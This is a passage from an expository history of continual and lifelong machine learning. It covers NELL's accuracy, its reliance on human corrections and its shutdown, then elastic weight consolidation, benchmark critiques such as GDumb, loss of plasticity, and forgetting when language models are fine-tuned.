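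NELL's reading ability could improve while the precision of its new beliefs fell. Suppose that of the 100 names each version ranks as most likely to be rivers, an early version gets 80 right and a later one gets 90. If the later version has already stored the famous rivers, its newest additions might all be obscure streams, and half of them might be wrong.

The tests also differ in weighting. The 2010 test weighted each category by its output, so thousands of false card games pulled the average down, while the 2014 test weighted each predicate equally. For record labels, cities, magazines and card games in the last third of the 2010 run, precision was about 46% when weighted by output and 69% when weighted equally.

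Leaving out predictions that people had already corrected probably makes all the versions look more accurate than they were, because most of these predictions were known errors. It probably helps the early versions most, because people had more time to find the typical mistakes of those versions. The 85% may therefore be too high, and the improvement over time may be larger than it looks.

Precision varied widely between categories around this average. Over the 1,000 most confident predictions, it was well above 95% for rivers, body parts and physiological conditions, but well below 50% for machine learning authors and capital cities. There are only about 200 countries, so a list of 1,000 capitals has to be mostly wrong unless it contains many former capitals and alternative names. Many of the false machine learning authors were other computer scientists, for whom NELL had no category to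 provide negative examples. NELL had also learned that names ending in "layer" were positions in sports teams, so it accepted "defence layer" and "cloud layer".

### How much of the gain was NELL's own?

In its first 58 months, NELL received 85,088 corrections from people, an average of 1,467 a month, or only 2.4 a month for each predicate in its ontology. Nearly all the corrections marked a belief as wrong. Most came from the research group in the first two years, and later many came from visitors to the website.

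However, the count leaves out a lot of human work. In the audit after iteration 100, for example, the reviewer discarded 76,146 category beliefs in bulk. The count can't include all of these, because Mitchell and colleagues place 31% of all corrections, about 26,400, in iterations 100 to 166 and the remaining 58,700 in the rest of the run, and both figures are smaller than 76,146. The count also excludes the seed examples, the approval of rules and new relations, and the writing of new components.

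The upward trend had one early exception, which coincided with the burst of corrections. The version from iteration 166 was more precise than those from iterations 261 to 731. Mitchell and colleagues think the corrections probably caused a temporary boost. If so, NELL lost some of that accuracy when it went back to training mostly on its own output, and took hundreds of iterations to recover it. This is evidence against steady self-improvement, at least for that part of the run.

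The later years are more favourable. According to the 2018 article, human input dropped while reading accuracy kept rising, which we wouldn't expect if accuracy depended only on the current rate of correction. But corrections can have lasting effects. After someone deletes "persistent cookies" from the baked goods category, the classifiers no longer train on it and may avoid hundreds of related mistakes.

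New software is another possible cause. The test apparently used the same components to retrain every version, so the differences between versions should come from their knowledge bases. But people added components during the run, and these helped build the later knowledge bases. The group could have separated the causes by running two copies of the knowledge base from iteration 166, one with further corrections and one without. Mitchell and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

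NELL's own learning probably contributed, since a few corrections per predicate can't directly account for millions of new beliefs. But people kept correcting and extending the program, so we can't tell from the results how it would have done alone.

### When classifiers agree

A learner working alone would need a way to detect its own errors, but it can measure only its consistency. Mitchell called this "the core problem" in a 2017 talk.

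Agreement between two classifiers can rise for a good reason or a bad one. If they are wrong e₁ and e₂ of the time, and both wrong together e₁₂ of the time, their rate of agreement is

a₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

Suppose two classifiers start with error rates of 10% and 20% and make their errors independently. They are both wrong 2% of the time and agree 74% of the time. Some months later they agree 86% of the time. Their error rates may have halved to 5% and 10%, with the errors still independent. Or neither may have improved, and they may now both be wrong 8% of the time because they have learned the same mistakes. Both explanations give exactly 86%, and both are plausible for NELL because its classifiers all trained on the same knowledge base.

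For three classifiers with independent errors, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014), solve the agreement equations exactly. Their solution is easiest to follow if we write xᵢ = 1 − 2eᵢ, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that guesses. Independence then means that

2aᵢⱼ − 1 = xᵢxⱼ

With the earlier agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62%, the products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. So x₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which gives x₁ = 0.8 and e₁ = 10%. The other two error rates are 20% and 30%. Error rates of 90%, 80% and 70% would produce the same agreement, so using the method requires assuming that the classifiers do better than chance.

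If the true error rates are still 10%, 20% and 30% but the first two classifiers are both wrong 8% of the time, those two agree 86% of the time and the other two rates of agreement stay the same. The formula then gives error rates of about 1%, 13% and 34%, which are too low for the first two. If the second classifier makes every mistake that the first one makes, the formula gives the first an impossible error rate of −1.6%. Platanios and colleagues also got some impossible values when they assumed independence for three of NELL's classifiers.

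They therefore developed a method that doesn't require independent errors. With N classifiers there are 2ᴺ − 1 unknown error rates, one for each classifier and one for each group that could be wrong together. The agreement rates provide only 2ᴺ − N − 1 equations, so many solutions fit. The method chooses the one closest to independence, by minimising

Σ (e_A − Π eᵢ)²

where the sum runs over all groups A of two or more classifiers, e_A is the rate at which the whole group is wrong together, and the product runs over its members.

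With only three classifiers, this may not help. The false solution of 1%, 13% and 34% fits the agreement rates with independent errors, so the sum is zero and the method would choose it. With a fourth classifier, four error rates have to fit six pairwise agreement rates. If the classifiers share mistakes, independent errors usually can't fit all six.

The test used four classifiers on 15 NELL categories, with about 20,000 labelled noun phrases in each. One classified phrases by their spelling, and the other three by nearby adjectives, nearby verbs, and the surrounding words and phrases. Platanios and colleagues estimated the error rates without the labels, then used the labels to check the estimates.

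| Data and method | Average error of the estimates, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| NELL, three classifiers, errors assumed independent | 2.82 |
| NELL, four classifiers, errors may be shared | 0.49 |
| The same, with only 50 noun phrases per category | 0.82 |
| Brain scans, four classifiers, errors may be shared | 10.97 |
| Brain scans, eight classifiers, errors may be shared | 4.36 |

For NELL, the method also ranked the four classifiers correctly in all 15 categories. These are very good results, but the first two rows don't show how much of the gain came from dropping the assumption and how much from adding a classifier. In the brain scan problem, eight people read a chapter of a Harry Potter book in a scanner, and the classifiers had to decide which of two passages matched a recording. The estimates were much worse for this problem, especially with four classifiers, so NELL's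 results may not hold for other problems.

Platanios and colleagues also measured how far NELL's classifiers were from independence. On average, two of them were wrong together roughly nine times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. At that ratio, two classifiers that are each wrong 5% of the time are both wrong 2.3% of the time instead of 0.25%. This is a long way from what NELL's designers had counted on when they let two weak sources establish a belief. (Three of the four classifiers in this test used the words around a name, so they probably shared more mistakes than, say, the spelling classifier and the web list component.)

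Two later papers share the title *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*. Platanios, Dubey and Mitchell (2016) replaced the equations with Bayesian models, and their estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy on two datasets. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) added logical constraints and did about as well on four. Constraints provide evidence that agreement alone can't. For example, if a name can't be both a city and an emotion, but all the classifiers for both categories accept it, some of them must be wrong even though they agree perfectly within each category.

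Growing consistency is evidence of growing correctness only if we know something about how the errors are related. NELL's constraints provided some of that knowledge, but retraining on a shared knowledge base could make the errors more alike over time. The published tests used one set of classifiers at one time, so they don't show whether the estimates would have stayed accurate if NELL had used them to guide its own training for years.

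Even a perfect estimate of reading accuracy would not show whether NELL's beliefs were true, because NELL could correctly read a false sentence. It accepted what the web repeated and didn't assess how trustworthy a source was. In the final report, Mitchell describes a program called FactChecker, which looks at whether a source uses objective or speculative language, but he still considers truth an open problem. The group also tried to use verbs like "elected" to detect when a fact, such as who is president, had changed, but Mitchell still called determining when beliefs were true one of NELL's greatest unsolved problems.

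### Repairs and reuse by others

Researchers outside the group also tried to improve the quality of NELL's beliefs. In *Using Markov Logic to Refine an Automatically Extracted Knowledge Base*, Jiang, Lowd and Dou objected that NELL and similar projects used heuristics instead of sound probabilistic inference. They used NELL's confidence values and constraints to evaluate all the candidate facts together. Their method, Markov logic, gives each rule a weight, so that a set of facts becomes less probable the more it violates the rules.

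In 2013 Jay Pujara and colleagues proposed a related approach called knowledge graph identification. It uses probabilistic soft logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1, to infer jointly which candidate facts are true.

As a simplified example, suppose NELL's components give "Salt Lake City" 0.9 as a city and 0.6 as a lake, and the two values may not add up to more than 1. The closest allowed values, by least squares, are 0.65 for city and 0.35 for lake. Now add a candidate relation, with a value of 0.9, that a certain stadium is in Salt Lake City. The relation's value can't exceed the value for city, so the closest allowed values become about 0.73 for both city and the relation, and 0.27 for lake. The evidence about the stadium therefore also strengthens the case that Salt Lake City is a city rather than a lake.

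NELL's Integrator checked the categories before accepting a relation, but didn't use the relation to reconsider the categories in the same iteration. In 2015 Mitchell and colleagues called Pujara's algorithm more effective and said they were upgrading the Integrator to use it. In 2018 they still described the upgrade as future work.

The knowledge base was useful despite its errors. Mitchell's group used it to help programs interpret single sentences, where repetition can't help. In "Mary caught the butterfly with the spots", the spots belong to the butterfly, but in "Mary caught the butterfly with the net", the net is what Mary used. Choosing correctly requires some knowledge of butterflies and nets. According to the final report, a program with such knowledge, including NELL's, did better than existing methods. NELL's beliefs also helped a neural network beat the previous best results on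 a standard test of extracting events and entities from text.

Meta-Guide lists two papers from 2018 that reused NELL's data. One converted NELL's output into a standard format for linked data. In the other, Xiaolong Wang, Yufei Ye and Abhinav Gupta combined NELL's graph with NEIL's pictures to recognise kinds of object for which the program had no training pictures. They chose this dataset partly to show that their method worked on noisy data.

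Noise is a bigger problem in a benchmark, where a false statement can count as the right answer. In 2017 Wenhan Xiong and colleagues used NELL's 995th iteration to create NELL-995, the best-known benchmark from NELL, which tests programs that fill gaps in knowledge graphs. In 2020 Tara Safavi and Danai Koutra criticised it because many of its statements were nonsensical or too general. A program could therefore score well by predicting NELL's mistakes.

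The computer scientist Stuart Russell also criticized NELL in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He objected that it had confidence in only 3% of its beliefs and relied on people to remove the false or meaningless ones, such as "Nepal is a country also known as United States". The 3% figure is correct but a little unfair, because the other 97% were mostly what the 2010 version had called candidates. His point about human help is stronger, given what happened after the burst of corrections.

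The knowledge base also had gaps. In November 2017 a user called fly (2017) reported in *NELL's "JSON0" API do not work* that an example query from NELL's documentation returned nothing. NELL had no answer to it at that moment. Bryan Kisiel of the NELL group replied that they had chosen the query because it was such common knowledge that they expected NELL always to have some answer, even a wrong one.

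### When NELL stopped

NELL seems to have stopped in late 2018 or early 2019, after about nine years. In September 2023, the newest facts on its home page were from September 2018, and the newest on its Twitter feed were from February 2019. The dataset described on Hugging Face includes accepted beliefs up to iteration 1,115.

The last posts listed on Carnegie Mellon University's public forum for NELL are also from early 2019. On 20 February a user asked about an outage, and on 6 March Heiko Paulheim wrote that the server had been unavailable for a while. The forum shows no reply to either.

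None of these pages explains why NELL stopped. The research contract had ended in April 2017, but Mitchell's final report mentions a new DARPA grant for work on common-sense knowledge that would include NELL. It also describes Spanish and Portuguese versions in progress and mentions a Chinese one, so the group was evidently not planning to give up the approach. Outsiders couldn't easily restart the program because nearly all of its source code was in a private repository.

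Mitchell's interests were already shifting towards neural networks. In the 2017 report he called deep networks "particularly attractive" because they had worked well and researchers could train many processing steps together, unlike NELL's separate components. He still thought that real understanding of language needed broad background knowledge, and he considered it an open question how to combine knowledge bases like NELL's with deep networks.

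## Neural networks and the turn to forgetting, 2016–2026

The deep networks that Mitchell found promising lost earlier abilities when trained on one dataset after another, as McCloskey and Cohen's arithmetic network had in 1989. Researchers usually avoided the problem by mixing the data from all the tasks, which required keeping all of it.

In December 2016 a group at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, proposed a way to train one network on several tasks in sequence without it forgetting the earlier ones. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) described continual learning as the ability to "learn consecutive tasks without forgetting how to perform previously trained tasks". This definition requires the learner to keep its old skills but, unlike Ring's, does not require it to build on them. The paper cites Ring only for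 a method that enlarges the network as it learns.

DeepMind's researchers weren't the first to study forgetting in deep networks, and they took one of their tests from work published in 2013. But their method, elastic weight consolidation, became a standard point of comparison after a journal published their paper in 2017. Aich (2021), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)*, counts the paper among the most cited on methods of its type. Most later research on neural networks uses "continual learning" in roughly DeepMind's sense.

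### Elastic weight consolidation

A large network can usually perform a task equally well with many different settings of its weights, so some solution to a new task B probably lies close to the one already found for task A. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) searches for such a solution by tying each weight to its old value, as if by a spring. The springs are stiffer for weights that matter more to task A.

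While the network trains on task B, it minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

where L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*_A,ᵢ is its value at the end of task A. The number λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ is the weight's importance, an entry from what statisticians call the Fisher information matrix. Near the solution to task A, it measures how steeply the error on task A curves upwards as that weight moves.

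A made-up network with two weights shows the effect. Moving the first weight damages task A eight times as much as moving the second by the same amount, so F₁ = 8 and F₂ = 1. Task B requires the sum of the two weights to rise by 2, and its error is half the square of any shortfall. With λ = 1/8, the three options are:

| Training on task B | Change in weight 1 | Change in weight 2 | Shortfall on B | Added error on A |
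| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Same penalty on both weights | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 2.7 |
| EWC | 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.20 | 1.4 |

The middle row uses the average importance, 4.5, for both weights. EWC learns more of task B than the equal penalty does and harms task A less, because it mostly changes the weight to which task A is less sensitive.

ELLA had used a similar approximation of the old tasks' error, but it needed a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which limited it to small models. EWC stores one importance value per weight, so the memory and computation it needs grow only in proportion to the size of the network. However, it ignores how pairs of weights matter jointly.

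Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits. They made each new task by choosing one random shuffle of the pixels and applying it to every picture. With plain training, the network forgot the first task as it learned the second. An equal penalty on all weights preserved the first task but left the network unable to learn the second properly. With EWC, the network learned many tasks in sequence with only a modest rise in errors. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), a replication with the same title as the original paper, confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning.

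In the harder test, an agent played ten Atari video games in random order, returning to each several times. Its score on each game ran from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1 because the agent never retained more than one game. With EWC, it learned several, though it did not match ten separate networks that each learned a single game.

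The agent with EWC also had a component that worked out which game it was playing and, for each game, a few reserved weights and a separate store of recent experience. The agents without EWC presumably had these aids too, so the comparison is still evidence that the penalty helped, but it isn't a pure test of learning without stored data.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also found a flaw in the importance scores. They took a network trained on one game and changed only combinations of weights that, according to the Fisher calculation, should not have affected its performance. The game score still fell, and they concluded that EWC is overconfident about which weights don't matter.

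### Digits in pairs

By 2022 there were dozens of methods for reducing forgetting, and many of their inventors claimed the best results. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) argued that these claims were hard to compare because researchers were testing their networks on different problems, often built from the same images.

Their main example splits the ten digits into five pairs. The network trains on one pair, then the next, and takes a test on all five at the end. The test can take three forms. For a picture of a 2, they are:

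| Type | What the network receives | What it has to answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task-incremental | the picture, and the fact that it comes from the pair 2 and 3 | is it a 2 or a 3? |
| Domain-incremental | the picture alone | is it the first or the second digit of its pair? |
| Class-incremental | the picture alone | which of the ten digits is it? |

In the domain-incremental version, the network doesn't need to identify which pair a digit comes from. If the pairs are 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on, it only has to classify each digit as even or odd. A more natural example is a car that has to drive in sunshine and later in snow, where the task stays the same but the conditions change.

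Van de Ven and colleagues ran the same methods on all three versions, 20 times each. These are some of the average accuracies:

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training in sequence | 84.3% | 60.1% | 19.9% |
| EWC | 99.1% | 63.0% | 20.6% |
| Replay of 100 stored pictures per digit | 99.0% | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| Replay of generated examples | 99.6% | 97.3% | 94.4% |
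| Training on all the data at once | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.2% |

EWC is nearly perfect in the first version and almost useless in the third. A network would score about 20% if it recognised the last two digits it learned and gave one of those two answers for every picture.

Van de Ven and colleagues suspect that the network fails because it is never trained to compare digits from different pairs. It learns to tell 0 from 1, and later 2 from 3, but no training example requires it to tell 1 from 2. EWC can preserve the first skill during training on the second, but it doesn't provide the missing comparisons. Replay, another name for the rehearsal that Robins had studied, does provide them. More elaborate ways of using the stored pictures rarely did better than training on them again. A-GEM, one well-known alternative, scored only 65.1% in the class-incremental version.

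EWC's success in the first version is also less impressive because separate networks scored slightly higher, at 99.6%. When the pair is always identified, a designer can divide the same number of weights among five small networks, one for each pair, so that nothing is forgotten. A shared network is justified only if learning one task improves performance on others, which is what Thrun and Mitchell had set out to achieve. On a harder test with a hundred kinds of object, only one of the methods compared beat separate networks by more than two percentage points.

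### A deliberately dumb method

A sharper criticism of the benchmarks had come two years earlier. In 2020 Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, in *GDumb*, introduced a method that makes no attempt to learn continually. The name stands for "greedy sampler and dumb learner", and it has two steps:

1. As the data arrive, GDumb stores examples up to a fixed limit and keeps the classes balanced. With room for 500 pictures, it holds about 250 of each digit after the first pair, 125 of each after the second and 50 of each at the end. To make room for a new class, it deletes random pictures from the largest one.
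2. When someone asks for a prediction, it trains a new network from scratch on the stored pictures alone.

The network carries nothing over from one test to the next, and it trains on only 500 pictures, less than 1% of the digits available for training. Even so, it beat methods that could store just as many examples and also learn from the rest of the data as it arrived.

| Problem | Examples stored | GDumb | Best rival listed |
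| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten digits, learned in pairs | 500 | 91.9% | 87.9% |
| Ten kinds of object, learned in pairs | 500 | 45.8% | 40.0% |
| Ten kinds of object, learned in pairs | 1,000 | 61.3% | 49.3% |
| A hundred kinds of object, in 20 groups | 2,000 | 45.2% | 63.8% |
| A hundred kinds of object, with the task known | up to 1,105 | 60.3% | 68.5% |

In the first three rows, the network has to choose among all the classes, and the methods compared with GDumb may use each example only once unless it is in their memory. The fourth row gives accuracy averaged over the whole sequence. At the end of that sequence, GDumb scored 24.1%, about half the 46.9% scored by the best of the other methods.

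Prabhu and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results for GDumb in "almost all" their experiments, but it does badly when there are many classes and only a few stored examples of each, as one would expect of a method that ignores everything outside its memory. Its wins still cast doubt on the benchmarks, because a method with no continual learning can win only if the test measures something else, in this case the ability to train a decent classifier on a few hundred pictures. Prabhu and colleagues also object to the usual assumptions behind such tests, especially that tasks arrive in separate blocks with no class in common and that someone tells the network which task it faces.

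Defenders of more complicated methods usually argue that storing data and retraining won't scale. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had made the point about storage in 2016, when they called replay impractical because the store has to grow with the number of tasks. GDumb's store has a fixed size, but it holds fewer examples of each class as new classes arrive.

GDumb trained faster at this scale, taking 60 seconds on a slower processor, while EWC took 250 and GEM, a popular method that constrains each update with stored examples, took 5,238. However, GDumb has to retrain from scratch whenever someone wants an answer after the data have changed. If it were tested after each of ten tasks, it would need about 600 seconds and lose its advantage over EWC. Most organisations could not afford to keep retraining a model that costs millions of dollars to train. The defence is therefore reasonable for large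 systems, but a benchmark can support it only if it limits and measures both memory and computing time.

### When networks stop learning

Retraining from scratch also avoids a problem that researchers noticed later. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed that a network trained for long enough on changing data can become unable to learn new things. Unlike forgetting, which hurts performance on old tasks, loss of plasticity hurts performance on the task the network is currently training on.

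Their main test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They drew random pairs from 1,000 classes, so one task might be to tell cats from houses and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. This gives about half a million possible tasks. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 pictures and tested it on 200 others. They reset only the output layer before the next task and kept the other weights. The tasks don't get harder on average, so a falling score means the network is getting worse at learning.

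A well-tuned network classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task it did about as well as a linear model, which has no hidden layers, and with some settings it did worse. Dohare and colleagues found the same pattern with many network designs and learning rates. Thrun had hoped that earlier tasks would make later ones easier, but in these networks a long enough series made later tasks harder.

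A second experiment rules out forgetting as the cause. The network learned to recognise five classes of object, then ten, and so on up to 100, while still training on all the old pictures. After each step, Dohare and colleagues compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same data. At first the old network did better, so its earlier learning helped. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower than the new network's.

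The most dramatic failure came in reinforcement learning. A simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, learned to walk using PPO, a widely used algorithm. Its performance improved for about 3 million training steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. Its surroundings had not changed, but an agent's behaviour determines what data it receives, so the data keep shifting as it learns.

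Many units in the failing networks had become dormant, almost never producing any output, and others had come to duplicate each other. The weights had also grown steadily. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) adds a clue to the cause by showing that networks built only from linear layers don't lose plasticity. Such networks can't represent anything nonlinear, so they are not a solution in themselves.

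Dohare and colleagues propose continual backpropagation, which trains the network as usual but also replaces a few of its least useful units with new ones. A unit's usefulness is a running average of

|output| × Σ |outgoing weights|

so a unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 at that moment. The program gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. As with the units that CHILD added, the zeros ensure that the newcomer doesn't disturb what the network already does. It also gets a period of protection, since its score starts at zero and the program would otherwise replace it again at once. Replacement is rare. In a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of 0.00001 per step, it happens about once in 200 steps.

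With this change the network kept its ability to learn over 5,000 ImageNet tasks, and the gap with retraining disappeared in the hundred-class test. L2 regularization, a much simpler remedy that pulls all weights a little towards zero at every step, was also enough for the network to keep improving over the same 5,000 tasks. In the walking experiments, continual backpropagation needed some L2 regularization to work reliably. The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its results, because the failure is one of common training methods, and an old technique that needs little computation often prevents most of it.

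The ImageNet experiment measures only how well the network learns new tasks, not whether it can still tell cats from houses 2,000 tasks later. Dohare and colleagues also used fairly small networks. They considered a systematic study of large language models impossible because a single training run costs so much, and they note that plasticity loss may not occur over a small number of tasks.

### Updating language models

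A large language model learns to predict text from a huge body of data, and its developers then fine-tune it, adjusting it for particular purposes. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on answers that someone else has written. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and a program rewards the good ones. Several groups found in 2025 that the choice between these methods greatly affects how much a model forgets.

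In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one new task at a time and tested them on the other tasks, mathematics problems and two sets of safety tests. For supervised training, they used correct answers from a much larger model. The table shows the gain on the new task and the average loss on everything else, in percentage points. A negative loss is a small improvement.

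| Model | New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
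| Qwen 2.5 7B | general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The model learned more with supervised training in three of the six cases but forgot more in all six, usually by a wide margin. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then didn't reach the same level on the new task.

Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting because the model trains on its own current answers. Chen, Razin and colleagues removed other features of the algorithm one at a time, including a penalty for moving away from the original model, and in most cases forgetting stayed low. They then tried supervised training on the model's own correct answers. The model still forgot a great deal when all the answers were generated before training began, but it forgot little or nothing when a new set was generated at the start of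 each pass through the data.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, reach the same conclusion about the model's own answers and offer a theory of why those answers help. Most tasks have many correct solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does. They illustrate this with a small network that has to classify a digit as even or odd and may answer with any digit of the same parity.

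Suppose that for a picture of an even digit the network answers "4" with probability 0.6, "8" with 0.2 and "7", which is wrong, with 0.2. Rewarding correct answers removes the 7 and leaves "4" at 0.75 and "8" at 0.25. A teacher who always writes "8" moves the network to "8" with probability 1. Both solutions are perfectly correct. A standard measure of the distance between the new probabilities q and the old ones p is the KL divergence,

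D = Σ q · ln(q / p)

which is 0.22 for the first solution and 1.61 for the second. In experiments with this small network, the divergence accounted for 93% of the variation in forgetting, and a version with p and q exchanged accounted for 96%. For language models the figure was 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested how well changes in the weights predict forgetting. Even when scaled by Fisher importance, as in EWC, these changes accounted for only 58% of the variation in forgetting in the small network. This suggests that it is better to hold a network's behavior steady than its weights. But the theory isn't settled, since Chen, Razin and colleagues found that the link between divergence and forgetting didn't always hold in their experiments.

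Supervised training doesn't necessarily cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the small network on the correct labels closest to its existing answers, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports that a model with 3 billion parameters learned to answer science questions more slowly with reinforcement learning than with supervised training.

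### Longer sequences

Chen, Razin and colleagues, and Shenfeld and colleagues, mostly measured the effect of a single update. *Taming the Implicit* (2026) tested models that handle both text and pictures over six stages of training. Models trained with reinforcement learning again forgot much less overall than those given supervised training, but after holding steady for most of the early stages, they forgot a good deal in the later ones. A model's resistance to forgetting after one update is therefore weak evidence of its resistance after many. In the same comparison, EWC did no better than plain supervised training.

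Replay has held up better. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on a sequence of tasks and mixed in each model's own answers to earlier tasks. In the worst case without replay, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 13.93 points by the end of the sequence. Replaying 10% of the earlier material reduced the drop to 0.65 points, and replaying 1% reduced it to 2.29. Silver and Mercer's task rehearsal worked in much the same way in 2002.

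None of this helps much when a model has to learn a fact it has never seen. The model will almost never produce the fact by itself, so reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They objected that replay requires a model to rehearse more and more data as it gains experience, and they changed the model's design instead.

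In their model, which has 1.3 billion parameters, one of the 22 layers is a memory with a million slots. Each word or piece of a word uses only a small number of slots, so the program can store a new fact by changing a few of them and freezing everything else. It picks slots that the new fact uses heavily and ordinary text uses rarely. The score of slot i is

[c(i) / Σ c(j)] · ln[(B + 1) / (b(i) + 1)]

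where c(i) is how often the new material uses the slot, B is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference set, here 1,000, and b(i) is how many of those batches use it. Suppose one slot accounts for 5% of the uses but occurs in all 1,000 batches. Its score is 0.05 × ln(1,001/1,001) = 0, so it stays frozen. A slot with 2% of the uses that occurs in only nine batches scores 0.02 × ln(1,001/10), or about 0.09, and is a good place for the new fact.

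Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 facts from a trivia quiz, one after another, each in many paraphrases. They measured its score on a different set of general knowledge questions before and after. The score dropped by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. It dropped by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small number of added weights. With sparse memory updates it dropped by 11%, and the model learned at least as many of the new facts.

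The comparison has some weaknesses, because the model with the memory layer started with a higher score and used a different training algorithm from the others. Lin and colleagues had tried the same algorithm for all of them, though, and the sparse method still caused the least forgetting. The choice of slots also mattered, because updating every slot that the new facts used caused much more forgetting. EWC rests on a similar idea, but it slows changes to important weights throughout the network, while this method leaves nearly all weights unchanged.

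Lin and colleagues trained their model with a memory layer from the start, but existing models lack such a layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already trained models and again finds rapid learning with little forgetting. Both papers deal mainly with facts, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a model can instead look facts up in a collection of documents. They want models to improve with experience at skills such as programming, where looking things up helps less, but they haven't tested their method on such skills.

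## Are continual, incremental and lifelong learning the same thing?

Most surveys treat the three terms as synonyms. Parisi, Kemker and colleagues (2018), in *Continual Lifelong Learning with Neural Networks*, define both continual and lifelong learning as taking in new knowledge over time while retaining what was learned earlier. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning*, add incremental learning and write that much of the literature uses the names "without a strict distinction". They explain that all the names fit because the material arrives incrementally and over a lifetime.

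There are good reasons to treat continual, incremental and lifelong learning as one field. Neural networks trained under any of the three names face the same obstacle, catastrophic forgetting. The measures used to evaluate them have also converged. *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (2025) describes certain measures as specific to lifelong learning, but Wang and colleagues list most of them for continual learning. The researchers overlap too. Bing Liu, who wrote the textbook on lifelong learning with Zhiyuan Chen, and Gido van de Ven, who distinguished the three types of incremental learning, both co-wrote *Continual Learning* (Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues, 2023), which treats all three terms as names for one field.

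Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020) write in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning researchers often use "continual", "lifelong" and even "multi-task" interchangeably because the problem is so general that they have struggled to define its scope. If they are right, the shared terms are weak evidence that researchers are studying the same problem.

Liu (2020), in *Learning on the Job*, takes a middle position. The names "basically mean the same thing", but research on lifelong learning has mostly tried to use old knowledge to learn a new task better, while research on continual learning has mostly tried to prevent forgetting. Ideally a learner would do both, but this depends on the tasks. Diagnosing heart disease and assessing loan applications have little in common, so a network that learns both can only try not to forget. Old knowledge can help more when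 the tasks are to judge whether reviews of different products are positive, because "great" and "terrible" mean much the same in all of them. Liu cites a method for this problem that learned new tasks better and raised accuracy on old ones by 3% on average, although accuracy on some old tasks fell significantly.

That is a good argument for treating transfer and forgetting as parts of one problem. It also means that a result about one may not be evidence about the other. For example, a method that preserves a heart disease model while learning about loans, which are unrelated, has not been shown to transfer anything.

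Liu's main complaint, which applies to research under both names, is that people still choose the tasks, supply the data and train the model, which stops learning once it is in use. In what Liu calls on-the-job learning, a system would notice something unfamiliar, obtain its own training data, and learn from them without interrupting its work. For example, a self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar black patch on the road could watch the cars ahead drive over it safely and infer that it is harmless. Researchers had studied how to notice new things and learn them incrementally, but in Liu's view they had done little on how a system could get the labels itself.

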